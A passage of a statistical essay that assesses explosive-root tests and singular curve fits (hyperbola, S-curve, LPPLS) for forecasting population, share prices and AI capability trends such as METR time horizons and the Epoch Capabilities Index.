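The curve matched population well for more than 25 years after its publication, but population fell behind it from the late 1980s. Five weeks before the singularity, the curve gives about 2 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

The growth rate fell below the rate implied by the curve in the 1970s, about a decade before the population itself fell below the curve. On this curve, the annual growth rate is 1 divided by the years left, so it should have reached 2% in 1976 and 2.5% in 1986. The actual rate peaked at around 2% near 1970 and then declined. The forecast of the population level was still excellent until 1987.

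In 2001, Johansen and Sornette put the critical time later, at 2052, give or take ten years, and argued that both world population and share indices were heading for it. They expected an abrupt change of regime rather than an infinite population. The acceleration in population had ended long before they published.

The forecast date for US shares has not yet arrived. Grobys (2023), in *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market*, refitted the model to monthly S&P 500 data up to November 2022 and estimated a critical time of June 2050, with a 95% interval from December 2043 to December 2050. That interval is much too narrow, since the critical times from his later fits to the same data, described earlier, spanned about 150 years.

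His forecast for gold will be testable much sooner. He fitted the model to daily futures prices from December 2015 to June 2024 and put the critical time at 6 October 2029, with other versions of the fit giving dates up to 5 November. A one-month range five years ahead is bold, because the model's estimates scattered by about half the remaining time even when the formula was exactly right. He has not said how large a fall would count as a success.

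## Whether explosive-root tests suit AI progress data

Share prices are recorded daily in dollars, and some records go back more than a century. Measures of AI capability are published a few times a year, go back only a few years, and mostly use scales that researchers invented for the purpose. Two series, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, are long enough to consider for an explosive-root test.

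### The METR and Epoch series

To measure a time horizon, METR gives a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, measured as the time a skilled person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

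In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this fit, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 11 hours 59 minutes. Since 8 May METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The 8 May update was still the latest on 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

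The other series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assume that a model's score depends on the gap between the two. Fitting all known scores at once puts models on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

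| | METR time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Recent value | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Number of points | 26 evaluated models, fewer of them records | 18 records since March 2023 |
| Typical error | Often a factor of 2 either way | About 3 points either way |
| Unit | Hours of human work | None |

The count of 26 comes from the blogger Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results. Epoch lists 23 record models, 13 of them reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But five of the other ten scored below the reasoning models of the time, so only 18 set an overall record.

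### What researchers have run instead

There appears to be no published SADF or GSADF test on an AI capability series. The closest work uses custom detectors. Ho and colleagues fit a line with one bend to the frontier scores and report an acceleration if the slope after the bend is at least twice the slope before it. In their simulations, the method found a true doubling of the pace within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one series in four really accelerated and the detector caught every one, fewer than half of its alarms would be right.

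Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the statistics of time series. *Jolting Technologies*, a 2025 proposal for detecting superexponential AI progress, instead smooths a benchmark series and estimates its third derivative, the rate at which the acceleration changes. It reports good results on synthetic data. But taking differences magnifies noise. If each score has an independent error of 1 point, the third difference of four neighbouring scores has an error of √20, or about 4.5 points, so the result depends almost entirely on the smoothing.

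SADF and GSADF have an apparent advantage in their theory of false alarms, but AI data mostly violate the assumptions behind it.

### Steady progress is strong drift

A horizon that grows at a steady percentage rate has an explosive root in raw units, like the savings account in the first section. Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, which means a monthly root of 1.18 when the horizon is measured in hours. The test therefore has to use the logarithm of the horizon.

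Steady growth has a root of 1 in logarithms, but the standard critical values also assume negligible drift, and the drift here is large. Epoch's index already behaves like a logarithm, since it rises in a fairly straight line while the horizon grows exponentially. Its 18 records rose by an average of 2.13 points per record, with a standard deviation of 1.81. Over the 17 gains, drift adds about 36 points, while shocks with that standard deviation would typically move a driftless random walk by 1.81 × √17, or about 7.5 points. The drift's contribution is about five times as large, so it can't be treated as negligible.

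Those critical values hold only if η is above 0.5. Skrobotov's formula estimates η as minus the logarithm of the drift, divided by the logarithm of the sample size. Dividing the drift by the size of a typical shock gives 2.13/1.81 = 1.18, so with 18 records the estimate of η is about −0.06. The estimator can be biased in short samples, but this estimate is far below 0.5.

Strong drift changes the distribution of the ADF ratio because it makes the level of the series nearly proportional to time. For example, a series that gains about 2 points per step is near 2n after n steps. Regressing gains on the level is therefore almost the same as regressing them on time. If progress is steady, the gains vary randomly around a constant average and are unrelated to time. The estimated slope is then as likely to be positive as negative, and its ratio to the standard error follows the ordinary t-distribution,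 which is close to standard normal in a reasonably large sample.

The ratio is positive in fewer than 5% of random walks without drift, but in half of those with strong drift.

Phillips and colleagues give a 95% SADF critical value of 1.05 for 100 observations and a minimum window of 0.4. The SADF statistic is the largest ADF statistic over a set of windows, one of which is the whole sample. For a steadily growing series, the whole-sample statistic is approximately standard normal, so it exceeds 1.05 about 15% of the time. The test therefore gives a false alarm in at least about 15% of such series, instead of the intended 5%.

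Including the other windows makes the false-alarm rate much higher. Under strong drift, the ratios from two windows that share a starting point have a correlation of (n/m)^1.5, where n is the shorter length and m the longer. For 40 and 100 observations the correlation is 0.25, so the two windows are almost separate chances of a false alarm. Together they give at least one false alarm in about 26% of series. A rough calculation for all 61 windows puts the rate at about half. The critical value would have to be about 2.5 to bring the rate back to 5%.

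Phillips, Shi and Yu (2011) report in *Specification Sensitivity in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Explosive Behavior* that both the theory and the performance of the SADF test depend on the null hypothesis and the form of the regression. Skrobotov adds that their later GSADF work concentrated on weak drift as the more relevant case in practice. Strong drift is the relevant case for AI progress, so the critical values in the GSADF tables are the wrong ones to use.

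An analyst can easily simulate the right critical values. But under strong drift the test in effect checks whether the gains have grown over time, and an ordinary regression of the gains on the date can test that with textbook critical values. SADF then adds only its search over windows.

### Eighteen records, unevenly spaced

For 26 observations, the usual rule gives a minimum window of nine. Nine values give eight changes, and estimating the constant and the slope leaves six degrees of freedom to estimate the noise. Adding one ψ term leaves four. The first eight models would have no test statistic. Only some of the 26 models METR evaluated set records, so a test on records alone would have even less data.

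It is also hard to extend the sample to earlier models. When METR moved to its present task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some older models were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a different tool set-up. A longer series therefore has to join results from two suites, and a bend at the join could come from the change of suite.

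AI models are also released at irregular intervals, while the regression assumes equal ones. In Epoch's data, 352 days passed between GPT-4 and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, but only 16 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. An analyst can treat each record as one step or use the record score at the end of each quarter. The table shows the results of the ADF regression, without ψ terms, on Epoch's scores using both methods.

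| Length of a step | Window | ADF ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One record | All 18 records | −0.46 |
| One record | First 8 records, GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 |
| One record | First 7 records, GPT-4 to o1 | 2.50 |
| One quarter | All 14 quarter-ends, March 2023 to June 2026 | 1.55 |
| One quarter | First 6 quarter-ends | 19.1 |

The whole sample shows no sign of an explosive root when time is counted in records, but the same scores give a ratio above the published SADF threshold of 1.05 when time is counted in quarters.

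The GSADF result in records depends on how the analyst rounds the minimum window, which makes the test a poor choice here. For 18 records the rule gives a minimum window of 7.8. Rounding down to 7 gives a largest ratio of 2.50, above the 99% critical value of 2.08 that Phillips and colleagues give for 100 observations. Rounding up to 8 gives a largest ratio of 1.24, below their 95% value of 1.48. The correct critical values for so few records would be higher, so neither result should carry much weight.

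The 19.1 is an artefact of a different kind. Epoch's record barely moved for a year after GPT-4, then rose 3.5 points in one quarter. Because the early gains hardly varied, the standard error is tiny, and the first real movement looks enormous relative to it.

Interpolating between records doesn't add information either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in four ways, one of which draws straight lines between records and takes a value for every day. This is sensible when comparing fitted curves, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress, and Epoch's conclusions held in all four versions. But it would make an explosive-root test badly misleading. The 18 records become 1,184 daily values, and the minimum window falls to about 74 days. Suppose one such window covers 37 days of slow growth and then 37 days at twice the pace. Because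 the interpolated lines have no noise, this one ordinary change of pace gives an ADF ratio of about 14. Adding one lagged-difference (ψ) term would push the result in the opposite direction, since each day's gain predicts the next day's almost perfectly.

### Errors that bend the trend

Each point in these series is an estimate. Metavert lists the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. That interval spans almost two doublings, or about eight months of progress at 129 days per doubling, while Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5.

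If errors were independent from model to model, they would mostly hide acceleration. An overestimate makes one gain too large and the next too small, which looks like a return to the average and lowers the estimated slope. Errors that grow along the scale are worse, because they can produce acceleration where there is none. METR has found several candidates:

- The mistake it corrected in March 2026 had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it had made the trend too steep.
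- Estimates of how long people need for a task are noisy, and the longest tasks are probably overestimates. Allowing for this might reduce the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.
- Other reasonable curves for success against task length reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

A few tasks can also change the latest gain, which matters most for detecting an acceleration as it happens. Opus 4.6 scored unusually well on a handful of publicly available tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and its gain over Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4.9 hours, falls from 1.3 doublings to about 0.55. Both horizons are defensible. METR regards the high scores as legitimate, and Anthropic told METR, when asked, that it had not trained on those tasks.

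Keeping only records adds a bias of its own. A model is more likely to set a record if its error happens to be favourable, and the largest favourable error tends to grow as laboratories release more models. Near the frontier, Epoch's 90% intervals correspond to a standard error of about 1.8 points. If errors are independent, the expected record is about 1 point higher with five equally capable models competing than with two, which is roughly a month of progress at the recent pace. A record series also never falls, while the random walks behind the critical values fall about as often as they rise.

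### Scales without a natural unit

Ratios are meaningful for prices but not for Epoch scores, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80. Multiplying every score by a constant, or adding one, leaves the ADF ratio unchanged, so the choice of 130 and 150 as reference points does not affect the test. Stretching the scale unevenly can change the ratio.

The result of an explosive-root test depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. Suppose that models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive years. The scores have a root of 1, but the matching horizons, measured in hours, have a root of about 40. The logarithms of the scores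 rise by 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29, which is a slowdown. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

The data can't show which version of the scale is right. Ho and colleagues assumed an S-shaped link between capability and benchmark score for simplicity, and a different link would stretch the scale differently. Taking logarithms of task length in human hours treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from one week to two, though they may not be equally hard. An explosive root in log horizons means that human task time is doubling faster and faster, but whether capability is accelerating depends on how much capability each doubling represents.

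### The step in 2024

The best-established change in these series came in 2024. Ho and colleagues date a break in their scores to April of that year, when the rate of increase rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so their detector would not have flagged it. Epoch later found a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. In its September 2026 data, the frontier rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

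This explains the largest ratio in the record-by-record rows of the table. The gains up to June 2024 were between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The next two records, o1-mini and o1, gained 6.6 and 6.0 points, and the gains since then have averaged 1.8. A window that ends at o1 contains four small gains followed by two large ones, which is what the start of an explosive episode looks like. With the 7-record minimum and the published critical values, BSADF dating would misclassify a one-off improvement in how companies train models as a short bubble in capability, beginning with o1 in December 2024 and ending with the next record in March 2025.

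A lasting change in growth rate can also look like an explosive root, as Sollis found for breaks in drift. Suppose that horizons double every seven months for ten quarters and every four months for the next ten, with random shocks of 0.3 doublings a quarter. The growth rate is constant within each period. Over the whole sample, the ADF ratio averages about 1.9 and exceeds 1.05 in roughly four out of five series.

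It would take a long time to distinguish explosive growth from a steady four-month doubling time. A true explosive root of 1.02 a month in the log horizon would shorten the doubling time from seven months to four in about 28 months. Over the next 20 months, horizons would double 6.1 times, compared with 5 times if the doubling time stayed at four months, so the explosive path would end up 2.2 times as high. METR's intervals often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, so even then a single measurement could fit either path.

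The data don't exclude a slowdown either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits progress into a base component and a reasoning component, each of which follows an S-curve. On this account, 2024 was a single step up, and capabilities will level off soon unless another breakthrough arrives. Because there are so few models, the fit was tested only on the data used to produce it, so it is little evidence for the plateau. In June 2026 Epoch's record was still close to the straight line, about half a point above it. When Epoch compared eight curves, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of its four measures. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch says it can't pin down the growth rate. The fourth measure, based on coding problems where models have only five attempts and no outside tools,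 showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Where the tests would fit better

In one respect, AI progress suits these tests better than share prices do. A positive result for a price could reflect either irrational investors or explosive fundamentals. For AI, researchers are looking for the explosive fundamental itself, so they don't need to estimate a fair value first. If AI systems help to build their successors, gains should be larger when capability is higher, which is what a positive β in the regression means. And because a record series can't fall, a crash can't register as a boom.

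Denser series would remove some of the other problems. Revenue and computing power have natural units and no ceiling like the one in METR's task suite. Five years of monthly revenue give 60 observations and a minimum window of 14. Three years of weekly computing use give 156 and a minimum window of 24. These samples are still short compared with those Phillips and colleagues simulated, but the windows hold more than nine points.

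Revenue and computing power also grow steadily and fast, so the analyst would still need critical values for strong drift. Companies that publish sales only when it suits them would produce data as irregularly spaced as model releases. An explosive root in revenue or computing power would show that the industry is expanding faster and faster, which is weaker evidence about capability than a good capability series would give. Revenue can accelerate because a company raises prices or because customers expect more than they get, and computing power is an input to AI progress.

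### A simulation for METR-like data

Researchers could measure how badly the tests do on capability data, and whether the repairs help, with a simulation that copies METR's procedure. It would run as follows:

1. Generate the true log horizon of the frontier in several artificial worlds. One has steady growth with a doubling time of 188 days, which is METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. Another changes pace once, from seven-month to four-month doublings. A third has a one-off jump and no change of pace. The last has a monthly root of 1.02.
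2. Release models on the actual dates, or with gaps drawn at random from the actual gaps, and give each model a capability at or somewhat below the frontier.
3. Give every model the same 230 or so tasks in about 80 families, with none longer than 30 hours. Add errors to the task lengths. METR's own analysis implies that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4.
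4. Draw passes and failures for each model, fit the S-curve, and read off the estimated horizon. Because all the models face the same tasks, their errors will be related, as they are in METR's data.
5. Discard estimates above 16 hours and keep only the records.
6. Run SADF and GSADF with the published critical values, then with critical values for strong drift. Try steps of one record and steps of one quarter, and minimum windows of 7, 8 and 9.

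Five thousand series from each world should be enough. The steady world gives the false-alarm rate, and the explosive world gives the power and the detection delay, which researchers should measure in both months and model releases. They should report alarms in the two middle worlds separately, since those series speed up but have no explosive root. Running the bend detector of Ho and colleagues and a simple regression of gains on time on the same series would show whether the more elaborate tests perform well enough to justify their complexity.

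The steady world should also include a version in which measurement errors grow with the horizon, for example with the lengths of the longest tasks overstated by 30%. If the tests report an explosive root much more often in that version, then an explosive root in METR's real data could reflect errors in measuring the longest tasks as easily as a real change in the models' progress.

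## Singular curves fitted to AI progress data

An explosive-root test on METR's time horizons could show, at most, that progress is speeding up, while a singular curve also gives a date for the singularity. Several people have fitted such curves to the horizons since 2025, and one has proposed using the LPPLS model. Their dates depend on the units in which they measured errors, the family of curves they chose and how they defined capability.

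### A hyperbola with a date in 2026

In August 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, the writer of an online post fitted a hyperbolic curve to the horizons:

H = C/(ts − t)^q

H is the horizon, ts is the date when it becomes infinite, and q sets how abruptly that happens. With q = 1, the curve had a third of the error of an exponential, and larger values of q fit even better. The fitted singularity date was 6 November 2025 with q = 1, 6 May 2026 with q = 2 and 15 November 2026 with q = 3. The writer took the last of these as the limit of what was plausible.

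A critic then read the published code and found that the comparison was unfair to the exponential. The writer had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons in hours and the exponential to their logarithms, but scored both in hours. Suppose a curve is 20% off for two models, one with a horizon of 0.1 hours and the other with a horizon of 2 hours. The two errors count equally in logarithms, but in hours they are 0.02 and 0.4, so the squared error of the second is 400 times as large. A fit in hours therefore mainly matches the latest models, while a fit in logarithms weights equal percentage errors equally and scores poorly in hours.

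When the critic fitted both curves in hours, the exponential's total error fell from about 1.29 to 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. A second calculation gave an error of 0.209 for the hyperbola. The hyperbola also fit much worse than the exponential when both were fitted in logarithms. The writer accepted the correction.

The original results contained a hint of this, because the hyperbola's error kept falling until q reached 40, and a hyperbola with a large q and a distant singularity is almost an exponential. At q = 40, a curve growing as fast as the critic's exponential would reach its singularity about 22 years later.

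Later data supported the exponential less than the corrected comparison did. The table shows the horizon each curve implies for early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, counting a month of work as 167 hours.

| Curve | Singularity | Implied horizon, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | 6 November 2025 | no meaning |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6 May 2026 | 21 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 15 November 2026 | 10 hours |
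| Exponential, fitted in hours | none | 5.6 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours, or 7.2 hours without the public tasks. The higher figure is close to the hyperbola with q = 3, and the lower one is close to the exponential. METR had also changed its task suite in January, which may account for part of the rise. The curve with q = 1 has failed, since the date of its singularity passed with horizons still finite. The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola as of August 2025, but it didn't show that an exponential would forecast well.

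The date for q = 3 falls two days after the population singularity that von Foerster and his co-authors calculated in 1960. By early October 2026 this curve implies a horizon of about 3,800 hours, or nearly two years of work. METR's tasks are far too short to test that directly. But Li and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its report on its research in September 2026, still stresses bottlenecks and the need for human steering, which would be odd if its models could complete two-year projects.

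### A curve that flattens

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* draws the opposite conclusion from similar data. Besides the two-part model described earlier, it fits a single S-curve to 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2025, after which the horizon gains fewer hours each month. Its squared error is 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential.

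These two errors have the same problem as the hyperbola's error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the S-curve minimises errors in the horizon itself, and the comparison also uses that scale. The paper acknowledges that the curves optimise different things and are not directly comparable.

A more basic difficulty is that METR's doubling times shortened over this period, whereas an S-curve's doubling time lengthens from the start, because its logarithm bends downwards at every date. By the inflection point, the doubling time is twice its initial value. This mismatch has little effect on the fit because the early horizons, a few seconds or minutes long, contribute almost nothing to an error that gives most weight to the longest ones.

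An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of about 2.3 hours, so the ceiling must be below roughly 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that within three months of the last model in the fit, even with the public tasks excluded. The new task suite may account for some of the gap, but the single S-curve has predicted later progress badly.

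The two-part model is harder to dismiss because the slowdown it predicts would be recent. It dates the inflection of base capabilities to November 2024 and that of reasoning to 6 June 2026. Its error, 203.69, is much larger than the single curve's. The paper uses both fits to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not as forecasts, and they work fairly well for that purpose.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

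A fairer comparison fits every curve to the same data and measures error the same way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis using models up to GPT-5.2, does this. Its method comes from exam scoring and resembles the one behind Epoch's index, but gives a difficulty to each task instead of each benchmark. Longer tasks tend to be harder, but unlike METR's own analysis, the method allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

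The re-analysis then fits four curves for ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. On a score for predicting results left out of the fit, the four differ by at most about 6 points, too little to separate them. The fitted power law accelerates, which is slight evidence for superexponential growth within that family of curves.

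Their forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average date when the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals.

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
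| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The intervals are too narrow because the re-analysis treats the human completion times as exact. A METR statistician pointed out in reply that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who completed them, and that the times for the rest are estimates.

The re-analysis also fitted a model with a finite-time singularity to METR's data. The data contain almost no information about the singularity's date, so the fit barely changed the prior for it. An analyst who expected a singularity around 2030, or around 2040, would expect about the same date after the fit.

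Its claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long has held up less well. The argument was that METR ignored the spread of difficulty among tasks of equal length. METR replied that its method partly captures this spread, and the writer withdrew the explanation of what METR had computed. METR's statistician had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute matters less for forecasts than the shape of the curve does. With a straight line, changing the definition of the 80% horizon moves the 125-year date 20 months later, from December 2032 to August 2034. Keeping the definition and switching to a quadratic moves it 34 months earlier.

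Testing newer models on METR's present suite is unlikely to settle the question, because the three growing paths separate clearly only around horizons of a month, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

### Horizons measured against people

A different argument for a singularity starts from METR's use of a fixed 50% success rate to define the horizon. People also fail more often on longer tasks, and METR's fit to its human testers implies that they would succeed on about 3% of one-month tasks. One analyst therefore proposed measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's testers.

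METR's fitted curves make the log-odds of success a straight line in the logarithm of task length T. If the line is a − b ln T for the model and a' − b' ln T for people, they cross where

ln T = (a − a')/(b − b')

Model intercepts (a) are already higher than the human one, but model success rates fall faster with length, so b is above b'. If the intercepts differ by 1, the lines cross at a length of 7.4 minutes when the slopes differ by 0.5, 148 minutes when they differ by 0.2, and about 22,000 minutes when they differ by 0.1. This crossing point is the horizon, and it becomes infinite if the model's slope reaches the human slope, even though everything else stays finite. A steady improvement in the slope would therefore produce a singularity on a finite date.

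On this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 7 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. A hyperbolic fit predicted parity with METR's testers in mid-2026. The evidence for the hyperbola depended on whether the fit included the earliest models. The slopes are also so noisy that extrapolating them directly gives a date around 2029.

When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the human-relative horizon jumped to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The analyst rightly warned against taking the figure literally. METR's testers had weak incentives to succeed, and if better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon would be 36 minutes.

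The singularity more or less arrived early, in the sense that one fitted line had become about as flat as another. Ord draws on physicists' distinction between a singularity in the thing itself and one created by a choice of coordinates, as in an early description of a black hole that became infinite at its edge. Ord compares METR's horizon to a machine's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches the ordinary value of 100%. A system with an infinite METR horizon would complete that kind of task without fail, but it could still be poor at learning new skills or at work the benchmark leaves out.

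### A proposal to use the LPPLS model

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* (2026), Runchey proposes fitting the physicists' bubble model, LPPLS, to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, but does not carry out the fit. Runchey correctly concedes that METR's series is too short to estimate the model's seven parameters with confidence intervals, but argues that using it would force forecasters to commit to a prediction that could fail. According to Runchey, METR has not said what observation would make it abandon its exponential, whereas an LPPLS fit includes an estimated critical time: "If the singularity doesn't arrive in the predicted window, you have a failed LPPLS."

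The model's history in markets gives little support for this. An analyst can refit the curve to get a later date or count a plateau as the end of the boom, much as Johansen counted a slow decline in Japanese bonds as the predicted crash. A passed date refutes one fit only if the forecaster said beforehand what would count as the event. A forecaster can make the same commitment with an exponential. At a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon should grow about 50-fold in two years, so METR could promise to drop the exponential if the horizon grew less than 10-fold or more than 250-fold in that time.

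In the event Runchey describes, the horizon would stop being a finite, meaningful number. But with m between 0 and 1, as Runchey requires, only the slope of the LPPLS curve becomes infinite. An infinite horizon needs a singularity where the curve's value becomes infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025), which Runchey cites, defines both kinds of singularity separately.

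A time horizon can also stop being meaningful for a mundane reason, such as the 16-hour limit of METR's task suite. An LPPLS forecast with a critical time in May 2026, when METR began to warn of that limit, would have looked successful.

Runchey would also drop the hypothesis if the fitted m fell outside the range from 0 to 1. This can rule out steady exponential growth, where m is 1, but it is a weak test for a singularity because almost any curve whose logarithm bends upwards will give an m below 1. A double exponential would pass, and so would a single change of pace like the one in 2024.

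The remaining test concerns the oscillation. In the theory of market bubbles, it comes from a hierarchy of traders who imitate one another. Runchey suggests that AI companies similarly alternate between races to release models and pauses for safety reviews, training runs and fundraising, and that competition makes each cycle shorter than the last.

In an LPPLS curve, each cycle is shorter than the last by the same factor, so cycles of 12, 10, 8 and 6 months would not be log-periodic. With ω between 6 and 13, the factor is between 1.6 and 2.9. At a factor of 2, a 12-month cycle would be followed by cycles of 6, 3 and 1.5 months and then about three weeks, with the critical time 12 months after the end of the first cycle. Safety reviews and training runs are hard to fit into three weeks. Several of the causes of a pause, such as fundraising rounds, also take roughly as long whether or not a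 singularity is near, so they would produce cycles of fairly constant length.

The oscillation would also be small. A record horizon never falls, so the limit that a positive crash hazard sets on price oscillations applies here too. With m = 0.5 and ω = 9, the oscillation can be at most about 5.5% of the distance still to climb. If the curve had five doublings left before its critical time, that would be about a quarter of a doubling, while METR's errors are often a whole doubling in each direction.

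Runchey promises to treat the hypothesis as live if, within twelve months, someone finds an m in the right range, a significant oscillation and a critical time that holds up on new data. The check on new data is the valuable condition. In simulations by Grobys, more than 80% of the bubble-free series passed the conventional significance test on the gaps between data and curve, so passing that test would mean very little.

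### How much warning a perfect observer would get

Li and colleagues assume that an explosion is under way and ask how soon an observer could know it. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random moments, and each one multiplies capability A by the same factor. The average rate of arrival is proportional to A^ε, so better software brings the next improvement sooner. They take ε = 0.39 from Chan and co-authors' estimates of how research effort turns into progress, and set the initial pace at one doubling every 4.5 months.

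If every improvement doubles capability, each wait is on average 0.76 times as long as the one before. The waits average 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6 and so on, for a total of 19 months. Because the waits are random, the explosion comes after 9.7 to 31.9 months in 90% of histories. If each improvement adds only 1%, the randomness mostly averages out and the 90% range narrows to 15.5 to 17.9 months.

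If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the time remaining is always 37% of its average, however near the explosion is and even if the forecaster knows every parameter. In simulations by Brée and colleagues, the error in an LPPLS critical time was about half the remaining time. That error came from fitting parameters to noisy prices, whereas the 37% spread comes from chance alone.

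Unlike any real observer, theirs knows the starting date, the initial pace, and how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were explosive. It also sees every improvement as it happens and has to choose between only two possibilities, a constant pace and one that has been accelerating from the start. It chooses once, after a fixed number of improvements. The table shows how many it needs to keep the chances of a false alarm and of a miss each at 5% or less.

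| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Rise in capability by then | Average time taken | Average time left | 90% range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

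Large steps give little warning because each wait is a single random draw. A wait that averages 4.5 months will often last two months or eight, so the first few waits are almost no evidence of whether the average is falling. The evidence builds slowly at first and then quickly, because by the ninth wait the average is about two weeks under acceleration but still 4.5 months under a constant pace. Small steps give many more waits in the same time. The number of waits needed grows only as the two-thirds power of the number of steps into which the same progress is divided. Steps a tenth of the size therefore require only about 4.6 times as many observations, and the observer can decide sooner.

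The row for 1% improvements is encouraging only if someone can see all 130 improvements and date them exactly. Outsiders see model releases, which bundle many improvements, and measure them with large errors. According to Li and colleagues, a coarser version of the same record can't do better than the perfect one. An observer who also had to estimate the initial pace might need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If each improvement is a doubling, that would mean about 14 improvements instead of 9, which leaves less than two weeks.

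The result doesn't cover an alarm checked after every release, which needs protection against repeated testing, or an acceleration that begins at an unknown date, which is the case that matters for the bend in Anthropic's scores. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a sufficiently slight acceleration can't be told apart from no acceleration. All three problems make detection harder than the table suggests.

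The model omits computing power and data, assumes that improvements are independent of one another, and keeps ε constant. Li and colleagues say that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in real data, and that the times they report in months illustrate the theorems rather than forecast AI progress. The value of ε is also uncertain. They cite an estimate in which the returns to research could lie on either side of the threshold for an explosion, and a prior matching that estimate gives a 74% chance that the returns are above the threshold. Among those cases, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but 15% take more than five years.

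### Oscillations too small to see

The model also bears on Runchey's oscillation. When all improvements are the same size, each one speeds up everything that follows by the same factor. Physicists use this exact repeating structure to explain log-periodic patterns, and Li and colleagues calculated the size of the pattern. The rate of improvements does oscillate when it is averaged over many histories and time is counted back from the explosion. But if each improvement is a doubling, the oscillation is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the average rate, too small to detect, because the random timing of the improvements blurs the pattern.

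The size reaches 11% only when every improvement multiplies the pace of progress tenfold. That corresponds to an LPPLS ω of about 2.7, well below the range the usual filters accept. At ω = 6, the bottom of that range, the formula gives about 0.1%, and the size keeps falling steeply as ω increases.

This is an average across histories, and Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how visible the steps would be in any single history. It also depends on independent arrivals. Companies that watch one another might keep to a more regular rhythm, which would not smooth out in the same way. So the result doesn't rule out Runchey's mechanism, but it shows that a feedback loop advancing in equal steps is not enough to produce a visible oscillation.

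### Runaway growth without a singularity

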